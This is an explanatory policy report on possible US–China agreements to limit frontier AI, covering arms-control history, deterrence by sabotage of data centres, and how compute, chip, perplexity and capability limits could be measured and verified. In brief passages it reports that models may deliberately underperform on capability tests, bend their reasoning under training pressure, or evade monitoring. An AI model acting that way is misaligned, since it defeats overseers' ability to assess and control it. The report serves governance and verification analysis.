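| Both 10% | 72% | 36% | 108% | No |
| US 0%, China 25% | 80% | 30% | 110% | No |
| Both 25% | 60% | 30% | 90% | Yes |

With these expectations, both governments would have to put the risk at about 17% before any division satisfied them. If they agreed about who was winning, and China expected only 20%, it would be enough for both to put the risk at 1%. Disagreement about the likely winner can therefore block a deal even when both governments are afraid. Common measurements of what each country's models can do might help by making both forecasts more realistic, but they could also make a deal less likely if the leader concluded from them that its advantage was bigger than it had thought.

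The example leaves out a difficulty that Friedman stresses. Governments and technology change, so a division that seemed fair at signing may look foolish three years later. A country that expects to grow stronger under the agreement cannot easily promise not to demand better terms once it is stronger.

Friedman also objects that Plan A would require the United States to direct private industry as quickly as China can, and China to open itself to auditors as the United States might. Chinese leaders could understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under an international consortium that exposes their research. Chinese state media are already suspicious of American talk of safety. According to The Star, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States in early September of using safety boundaries to assert control over the technology.

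Rivals have solved a similar problem before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan limited their battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan accepted the smallest fleet partly because the other two promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made Japan safer near home. American codebreakers were also reading Tokyo's instructions to its negotiators, so the American side knew that Japan would settle for 60% of the American tonnage. The United States gave up a great deal too, since its building programme would probably have given it the world's strongest navy.

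A similar trade in AI might give China more access to chips in return for a limit that left the United States somewhat ahead. Friedman lists conditional relief from export controls among measures that could be worthwhile, although in September, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw no reason to ease the controls. But it helped in 1922 that the treaty saved the American government money on battleships that Congress was reluctant to pay for. Private investors pay for most frontier AI, so a limit would save Washington very little and would cost the investors revenue.

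### What the November supply-chain pact shows

By 16 November 2026, the United States and nine partners had signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared task. The signatories belong to Pax Silica, a coalition the State Department launched in December 2025. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) presents the declaration in the context of competition with China. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes the coalition's aim as competing with China over the supply chains that make AI possible.

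The pact supports part of Friedman's argument. Washington is organising its allies to preserve an advantage, and Beijing does see this as containment. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the supply chain. The pact also shows that the administration will sign international agreements on AI when they help the United States compete. In June, nearly three dozen countries joined the United States in another such agreement, which favours growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

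A deal with China may still be possible. The United States and its allies ran joint export controls against the Soviet bloc from 1949 and kept them in place through every major arms treaty of the Cold War. A coalition that controls the supply of chips can also use access to them as a bargaining tool. But its members may not stay united. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counted 24 countries in the group by the middle of the year, plus the European Union and Taiwan, so fewer than half signed in November. Bean also reports criticism of the group as non-binding and unfocused. Friedman warns that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would all bargain for their own interests in any larger agreement. The same would be true of an agreement that Washington wanted.

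### Why arms control is rare

The historical argument is that rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even when both would benefit. Two rivals that both double their armies often end up in the same relative position as before, only poorer, so they should prefer to agree on the old balance and save the money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, attributes their failure to do so to the inspections that an agreement needs. Each country must see enough of the other's forces to know that it is complying, but the same information can help it plan an attack. If no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, the two countries will not reach an agreement.

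Coe and Vaynman found evidence for this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They calculate that these three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors although he had secretly destroyed most of the banned weapons. His fears about the inspectors had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services.

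AI could make the conflict between inspection and security worse. Inspectors who saw enough of a data centre to rule out forbidden training might also learn how its models work or what the military does with them. Emery‑Xu and colleagues point to cyber weapons as an especially hard case. A government that lists the software flaws it plans to exploit gives its rival the chance to fix them, whereas explosives are just as powerful after inspectors count them.

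Rivals have reached agreements when they could check compliance from a distance or through narrow inspections. Foreign observers could watch a battleship under construction for years. By 1972, the Americans and the Soviets could count each other's missile silos by satellite, and their SALT I Interim Agreement relied on this. Large data centres are about as visible as silos, but the work inside them cannot be seen from outside, so an agreement about where the chips are would be easier to reach than one about how companies use them.

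Emery‑Xu and colleagues also find no clear case in which great powers held back a potent weapon without having a substitute for it. The main agreements between rivals fit this pattern fairly well.

| Agreement | What it limited | What the parties could still use | How they could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Cruisers and submarines | Observation of shipyards |
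| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | Fallout and other signals detectable from abroad |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | The threat of nuclear retaliation | Satellites and radar |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | No inspections, and the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
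| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of medium range | Other nuclear missiles, and bombers | On-site inspections for 13 years |

The ABM Treaty is the best candidate for an exception. No other weapon could stop a missile in flight, so the two governments gave up a capability they could not replace and sought security another way. A sceptic can answer that the defences of 1972 worked badly, which made them easier to give up. Nuclear weapons also have no substitute. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today, but the Americans and Russians have kept enough to destroy each other, so neither country had to do without them.

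History is therefore a much stronger argument against a long ban on advanced AI than against a temporary limit. An interim cap on training would let both countries keep their existing models, build specialised military systems and maintain their nuclear forces. It would resemble the 1922 limit on battleships more than a ban on navies. But a government that expects superintelligence to decide all future conflicts won't see its existing models as a substitute.

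The rarity of such treaties is also a poor guide to how likely one is, because the historical record covers few technologies and none quite like AI. A state in an ordinary arms race fears its rival's weapons, but a state developing AI may also have reason to fear its own systems. A limit would then protect the country that obeys it as well as its neighbours.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues think it is too early to say which kind of regime would work, and they do not conclude that a treaty is impossible. They find a strong precedent for one option, in which countries that have a technology keep it from spreading further and agree on norms for its use. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 while continuing to compete with each other. With a similar understanding about AI, Washington and Beijing would not have to argue over who leads. But Chinese developers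 often publish their model weights, so China would have to give up a successful way of winning users abroad, and the agreement would not slow the race between the two countries.

### Deterrence instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that rivals who can't agree to hold back might instead frighten each other into it. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

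Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that a country close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether or not it could control the AI, because it could dominate them if it kept control and the AI might harm everyone if it didn't. Rivals would therefore try to stop it. They could begin with spying and covert interference in training, move on to cyberattacks against data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the sites. Data centres are large and fragile, so the threat is believable, and a government that expects sabotage has little reason to try to build superintelligence. This deterrence requires neither a treaty nor trust between rivals, and the three think it already exists to some extent among the leading AI powers.

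MAIM is attractive because each country would enforce the limit out of self-interest. It also avoids much of the bargaining over relative power, since a country can damage a rival's data centre even if its own AI is weaker. But it requires more of governments than nuclear deterrence did, because a nuclear power can wait until it has been attacked before retaliating. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike first, possibly against a country with nuclear weapons, based on its estimate of what that country's AI would soon be able to do.

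A successful strike might also achieve little. After Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein responded by putting far more people and money into a secret weapons programme, as Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer showed in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). An attack on an AI project would destroy expensive chips, but staff would remember their methods, and copies of the model weights could survive elsewhere. Friedman's criticism of Plan A's vulnerable data centres also applies here. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive a first attack. If a valuable site cannot survive one, both sides are tempted to act early, especially during a false alarm.

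Company control of frontier AI also weakens deterrence. Washington can be deterred only if it can stop the training run that Beijing objects to, and Beijing will refrain from attacking only if it believes Washington will stop it. If an American developer privately develops a more capable model, the government could face an attack over a decision it did not make and may not have known about. Deterrence thus gives a state almost as strong a reason as a treaty would to supervise its own developers.

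Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states make clear which projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate, and build data centres away from cities. Rivals could do some of this without talking, but it would be safer to agree on the red line and on a way to ask about a suspicious site before attacking it. The Cold War powers came to a similar conclusion about their missiles. In June 1967, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would only speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Kosygin angrily replied that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later, after both countries had found such defences expensive and easy to overwhelm, the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty.

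## What an agreement could measure and limit

The ABM Treaty allowed each side 100 interceptor missiles at each of two sites. Each side could roughly count the other's missiles by satellite, and the unit being counted stayed the same for as long as the treaty lasted. Frontier AI has no comparable unit. Negotiators could limit the computing power used to train a model, the stock of chips, how well the model predicts text, its results on tests of dangerous abilities, or the research that improves it. The figures most closely related to danger are the hardest to check, and the most easily checked ones are only a rough guide to it.

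### Training compute

A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before starting it, so a government can refuse permission before the model exists. Several proposals set the threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The 2023 US order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶, and MacAskill's draft treaty would require permission above 10²⁷. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, uses 10²⁷ as its example of an outright cap.

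Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on 4 December 2026 that make this range look too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the count includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A 10²⁶ rule would therefore not have covered most of one leading company's releases that year.

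Vladimir Nesov, replying in the thread, thought the largest Claude models were probably exceptions that had used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and considered a figure of 3×10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5. If that is right, a 10²⁶ rule would have covered Anthropic's flagship but few of its other models, and a 10²⁷ cap would have stopped nothing the company released in 2026. Nesov guesses that a bigger run, which Anthropic has put off until January 2027, would take about 1.5×10²⁷, so the higher cap might first constrain the next generation of models.

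Anthropic now wants a lower threshold. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, and has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish thinks the change would affect Anthropic more than most developers because Anthropic trains more efficiently. A basic weakness of compute thresholds is that a company may need a licence when a more efficient competitor with an equally capable model does not.

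The parties would also have to agree on how to count training compute. If a developer spends 9×10²⁶ FLOP on a large model and 2×10²⁶ on a smaller one that learns from its answers, each run is below a limit of 10²⁷. Aguirre's rules would add the two together, which puts the smaller model over the limit. But a Chinese company that distilled a closed American model couldn't calculate the total, since American developers usually keep their training compute secret. Aguirre would leave out trial models that people looked at and discarded, although a company can learn a great deal from those.

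### How quickly a compute limit wears out

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. The table shows how much compute a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need in later years, both at that rate and at the threefold rate that the MIRI draft assumes.

| Years from now | FLOP needed, sixfold progress | FLOP needed, threefold progress |
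|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7×10²⁵ | 3.3×10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8×10²⁴ | 1.1×10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6×10²³ | 3.7×10²⁴ |

If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, a developer who obeys the MIRI draft's 10²⁴ cap could reach a result that now takes 100 times that much compute in about 2.6 years (log 100 ÷ log 6). At a threefold rate, it would take 4.2 years. By then, a run that now occupies 30,000 H100s for three months would need only 300 of them. Lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, as Anthropic suggests, would delay a developer who stays under it by about 15 months at the faster rate.

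These rates come from years in which companies kept buying more chips, and a cap might lower them. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that some new algorithms may show their value only in larger runs, so progress could be much slower if nobody could do those runs. But Davidson also thinks AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without hitting a compute shortage, and McCandlish expects faster progress as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms. Negotiators would have to choose a number without knowing which effect is stronger.

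One remedy is a threshold that falls on a schedule. The parties could agree at the start to divide it by six every year unless both vote to change it. If they later disagreed, it would keep falling. But it could fall too fast. If algorithms became only three times more efficient each year, after two years they would be 9 times more efficient while the threshold would be 36 times lower, so developers would be limited to what a quarter of the original threshold could achieve at the start. A falling threshold would also cover more developers over time, including smaller ones and some with no ambition to build frontier models, and each would need a licence.

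The other remedy is to restrict the research. If controls cut algorithmic progress from sixfold to twofold a year, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ would take 6.6 years. Restricting research is the only option that addresses the cause of the erosion, but it is also the most intrusive to enforce. Someone can test a new training method on a few chips and describe it as work on a cheaper chatbot. To tell the difference, officials would have to read code and question scientists. Some safety research would stop too, because, as Pachocki notes, advances in alignment and monitoring have been closely tied to general progress. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback made early AI assistants both better behaved and much more useful.

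### Chip stocks

A limit on the size of single training runs leaves out most of what a frontier company does with its chips. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for the third quarter of 2026 is close to $10 billion, enough for about 70 such runs. Much of that money pays for serving customers, but the same chips can run thousands of small experiments, or AI agents that do research.

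A limit on the number of chips covers all of these uses. Governments could make a first count from sales records and data-centre sites without inspecting any models. Better algorithms would still let a company do more with its chips, so this limit would also become less effective over time. But it restricts how many AI researchers a company can run at once, which limits on single runs do not. Aguirre's example limits this directly by capping the computing used to run AI at 10²⁰ operations a second, the peak output of 100,000 H100s.

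The disadvantage of a freeze on chips is that it would limit a hospital's use of existing models along with a dangerous training run. A company could also get around it by renting chips in a country outside the agreement. Even an honest count would depend on the unit. According to Nesov, older Nvidia chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but on Nvidia's new Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4. A Rubin chip would therefore count for 2.2 times as many H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed as by 16-bit speed, and each government would presumably prefer the measure that was better for its own hardware.

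### Perplexity

On 22 November Pachocki proposed a measure that follows the improvement in algorithms. A language model reads text in tokens, each a word or part of one, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To score the model, a tester takes text it has never seen and notes the probability p that it gave to each token that actually followed. For N tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

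perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a short text. Its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) ÷ 3 = 1.39, and its perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. This means its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

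OpenAI tests its models on some of its own code, which it keeps out of their training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives losses on this code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

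In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argued that developers should use loss to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much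 smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Pachocki had been more specific in September, suggesting that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce mandatory safety standards.

In a friendly reply, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Companies can shift the number by changing how they set up the training or the test. A cap on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan said "may be a more dangerous path", as The Rupture Brief reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping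 Point* (2026).

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out Kaplan's figures, which illustrate the first drawback. The index is Anthropic's internal measure of general ability.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. It would also have had little effect for a long time. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while reasoning models transformed what AI could do.

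Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models. A cap on loss might therefore have at most halved the pace of progress (the uncertainty range is 35% to 75% of full speed). Under a real cap, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, so the slowdown would probably be smaller.

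Pachocki's own September essay supports Kaplan's third point. He warns that a model under enough pressure to achieve very hard objectives can learn to bend its apparently well-meaning reasoning to fit the goal. A limit that encouraged more training under such pressure could slow progress and still make models harder to trust.

The second drawback is partly fixable. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' loss curves but not their levels. Loss per token also depends on the size of the tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 250, the one that divides it into 250 tokens scores 1.0 per token and the one that divides it into 200 scores 1.25. Ivanov corrected for token size and tested every model on text that appeared after its training data ended. A neutral tester could do the same for closed models,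 but would need access to the raw model before its later training, which companies don't sell. Even then, a company could hand over a distorted model. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, however capable it is.

Even when a developer reports its loss honestly, the trend is a poor guide to when it will reach a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A developer at 0.76 would reach a limit of 0.70 in about five months at the new rate, but in nearly three years at the old one. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had probably fallen behind on pretraining and applied two years of research at once. If so, the faster rate may not last. Epoch AI's capability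 index shows no matching jump. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at METR suggest that this is because models differ in how well they use long answers, which loss on single tokens doesn't measure.

### Capability triggers

A capability trigger sets limits based on what a model can do, regardless of how its developer built it. AI companies already apply such triggers to themselves. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how they name dangerous abilities in advance and link them to decisions about development and release. To test whether a model helps with biological weapons, for instance, evaluators might ask novices to attempt a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without. If 10% of the unaided group and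 30% of the aided group succeeded, the model would have raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. An agreement could require a pause for any increase above 15 points.

A limit based on capability tests doesn't become less effective as algorithms improve. But a developer can test a model only after training at least part of it, and by then someone can steal it. Tests are also better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A developer who wanted a low score could use weak prompts or withhold useful tools, and a model might deliberately underperform.

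Tests also become too easy. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, is typical. According to Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, and errors in the questions make it hard to get much above 93% honestly. Near that ceiling, the exam can't separate a slightly better model from a far better one. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that this matters for safety because companies justify releases partly by citing an upper bound on what a model could do, and a test the model has mastered can't provide one. The post suggests using unsolved problems instead, which would give models room to improve. But nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is until someone solves it, so negotiators could not easily write one into a trigger.

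Combining many tests in an index helps, provided everyone uses the same one. *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the research group, explains that Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's index and added hundreds of mostly internal tests, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. A shared index would need tests that both governments trust. If they published the questions, companies could train on them, but if one government kept them secret, the other would have to take its word for the results.

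The AI ability that worries Kaplan most is improving AI without human oversight. He proposes tracking general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has begun to report on that speedup, as well as on how AI agents are overseen and how compute is divided between uses. In it, Anthropic also promises to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

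An early attempt at such outside checking fell far short of what a treaty would need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An American agency could perhaps demand to see that evidence, but Chinese inspectors would be asking for exactly the information that the company was trying to keep from Chinese competitors.

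### Choosing for a short or a long deal

| Yardstick | Easiest way round it | Who could check it | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Better algorithms, or learning from another model | Officials with access to training records | A limit for one or two years; longer only if it falls |
| Chip stocks | Undeclared chips, or chips rented abroad | Governments, from sales records and sites | A limit in short and long deals |
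| Perplexity | More reinforcement learning | A neutral tester with new text and the raw model | An early warning |
| Capability tests | Hidden abilities, or training on the test | Government testers with full access | A trigger for more checks or a pause |
| Research limits | Secret or relabelled work | Officials who read code and question staff | A long halt only |

Compute and chips are the best basis for a deal of one or two years, because governments can define them quickly without agreeing on what intelligence is. But a compute cap has to account for efficiency gains. If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, a fixed cap would have to start at about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to keep today's 10²⁶-FLOP results out of reach for two years. That is far below the range in the proposals, and it would forbid new models much weaker than ones already on sale. A cap that started higher and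 fell every few months would forbid fewer models unnecessarily. Capability tests could run alongside it to catch capable models trained with less compute than the cap allows.

A fixed FLOP threshold can't work for an agreement that lasts five or ten years. Chip limits would still help, but the parties would also need a falling threshold, research controls, or both, and a joint body to replace tests as models mastered them. Research controls make sense only for governments that want to stop progress for many years, since they restrict scientific freedom the most and take time to set up. Governments that only want two years to negotiate can go without research controls and accept that the limits will become somewhat less effective.

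## Whether cheating could be detected in time to respond

A limit on chips or training protects a country only if it can learn of a violation while it still has time to act. For this reason, the International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect a state's diversion of plutonium or uranium within a month if the material is nearly ready for a bomb, and within a year if it needs much more processing. Nobody has set such deadlines for AI. They would depend on how soon inspectors could notice cheating and how soon the cheater would gain from it.

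### Declaring and finding chips

Verification would start with declarations. Under nuclear agreements, states declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and inspectors regularly check those declarations at the declared sites (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). Governments could declare AI chips in the same way, but they have little practice at checking such declarations, even at home. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers to report their own compute figures.

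New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, inspectors would need to watch the three companies that produce the fast memory in AI chips: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site and, if that failed, halt production.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources, matched only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the data centres that house them, although it was looking only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to an owner. Governments could do much better with sales records, tax records and a legal duty to register. They can also use satellites to reliably spot a data centre, mainly by its cooling equipment,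 if it draws more than about ten megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings of that size to check. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for undeclared chips to be the first part of verification to fail as better algorithms make it possible to break the rules with smaller clusters.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. Rodriguez and Cox report its estimate that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips.

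A register would reveal how much compute a country has and where it is. That may be acceptable for commercial sites, whose owners often advertise them, but less so for military ones. The register would also be a list of targets for any government planning to sabotage a rival's AI.

### Checking what the chips run

Inspectors could start work at declared sites immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the simplest method, in which inspectors visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. This would enforce a limit on chips but not on training, because enforcing a training limit requires knowing what the chips are calculating.

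Ansari reports that software can pick out AI training from power and network readings with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But the operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software against one who was. A meter inside each chip could count its operations directly. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a meter and another four years to get enough of them into use, so an agreement signed today could not rely on them before 2032.

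Inspectors may be able to check work done on existing chips by recording all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the inspectors' equipment store a hash of this traffic, a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. Inspectors could later choose a sample of the records and have the owner rerun the declared work to show that it produces the same traffic. If 1% of the records were false and inspectors picked 300 at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. This checks whether the owner described its work honestly, and officials would then judge whether the work was allowed.

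Another option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) explains that a large training run needs chips to exchange large amounts of data constantly, while answering customers' questions needs very little exchange between groups. Slow connections would therefore hamper training without affecting most commercial use. Scher warns that this may stop working if developers get better at training across distant sites.

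Rerunning work could expose a company's code or its customers' messages to whoever controls the computer used. The defenses in MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* would still allow secret leaks of a few thousand bits a second from a monitored site, which is too slow to coordinate a hidden training run. At 5,000 bits a second, copying out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, but copying out a page of text explaining a new training method would take about five seconds. Technical barriers can therefore protect model weights much better than they can protect ideas.

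When inspectors cannot tell what a site is being used for, the owner can switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm it. This reveals almost nothing, but the owner loses the use of very expensive equipment, so companies have a strong reason to help build better monitoring. The industry could easily afford Plan A's monitoring hardware, which Rodriguez and Cox estimate would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

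A two-year agreement could expire before its monitoring system worked. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the equipment will take one or two years, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that verification of data centres will be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This work could begin before either government has decided that it wants a limit.

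### Watching researchers and their projects

Research restrictions are harder to verify because an experiment may need very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want to test its ideas in a big data centre, where inspectors could look for unfamiliar training methods.

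The paper lists 28 possible measures. At a known AI company, full-time auditors could work on site, as regulators have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read the company's code and report only suspected violations, so human inspectors would see less of the code. Developers already use similar tools to find bugs. Inspectors would still need proof that the system had read everything and that nobody had tricked it.

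Governments could look for secret projects through spying, interviews with scientists and surprise inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, already lets inspectors interview staff and lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. No member has ever demanded one, perhaps because a government that accuses a rival and finds nothing loses credibility.

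Automation could make interviews with scientists less useful for detecting cheating, because a secret project could replace many of its scientists with copies of a capable model. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the greatest difficulty, since they could run both the experiments and the AI researchers. However, governments can monitor AI systems at declared sites far more closely than they could ethically monitor people.

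Reviewing code and monitoring scientists expose more than any inspection of hardware. A code reviewer sees the methods that companies guard most closely, and a government that tracks scientists' work and contacts can use the same powers against its critics. Scher lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the risks. An interim agreement that limits only compute and chips would avoid most of these problems.

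### Protecting whistleblowers

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way to discover covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme is an existing model for rewarding whistleblowers. It pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and lets them stay anonymous. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

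An AI agreement would also need a way for whistleblowers to report outside their own government, which may be the one cheating. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowing would expose few secrets if employees reported to a small body that kept trade secrets confidential. It would probably work better in the United States, where employees can hire lawyers and talk to reporters, than in a Chinese military laboratory, so Beijing would learn more from it than Washington.

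Governments also cannot control when whistleblowers come forward. In 1989 the Soviet microbiologist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described his country's secret biological weapons programme, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons.

### How much a hidden project could do

The AI Futures Project estimates that, despite all these checks, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That range is an 80% confidence interval, and the median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The estimate appears in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, the group's list of open questions. The team members had different intuitions and remain substantially uncertain.

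The estimate also assumes that the United States enforces the plan competently, and its record of keeping chips out of China is poor. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Owners may hesitate to declare chips they obtained illegally, so an agreement would probably need to offer them amnesty.

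A project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days, exceeding nearly every proposed training threshold. Plan A argues that such a project would still be slow relative to its goal. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But the scenario also estimates that stolen weights from an expert-level model could cut this to about two months, so guarding the weights matters at least as much as finding the last 1% of the chips.

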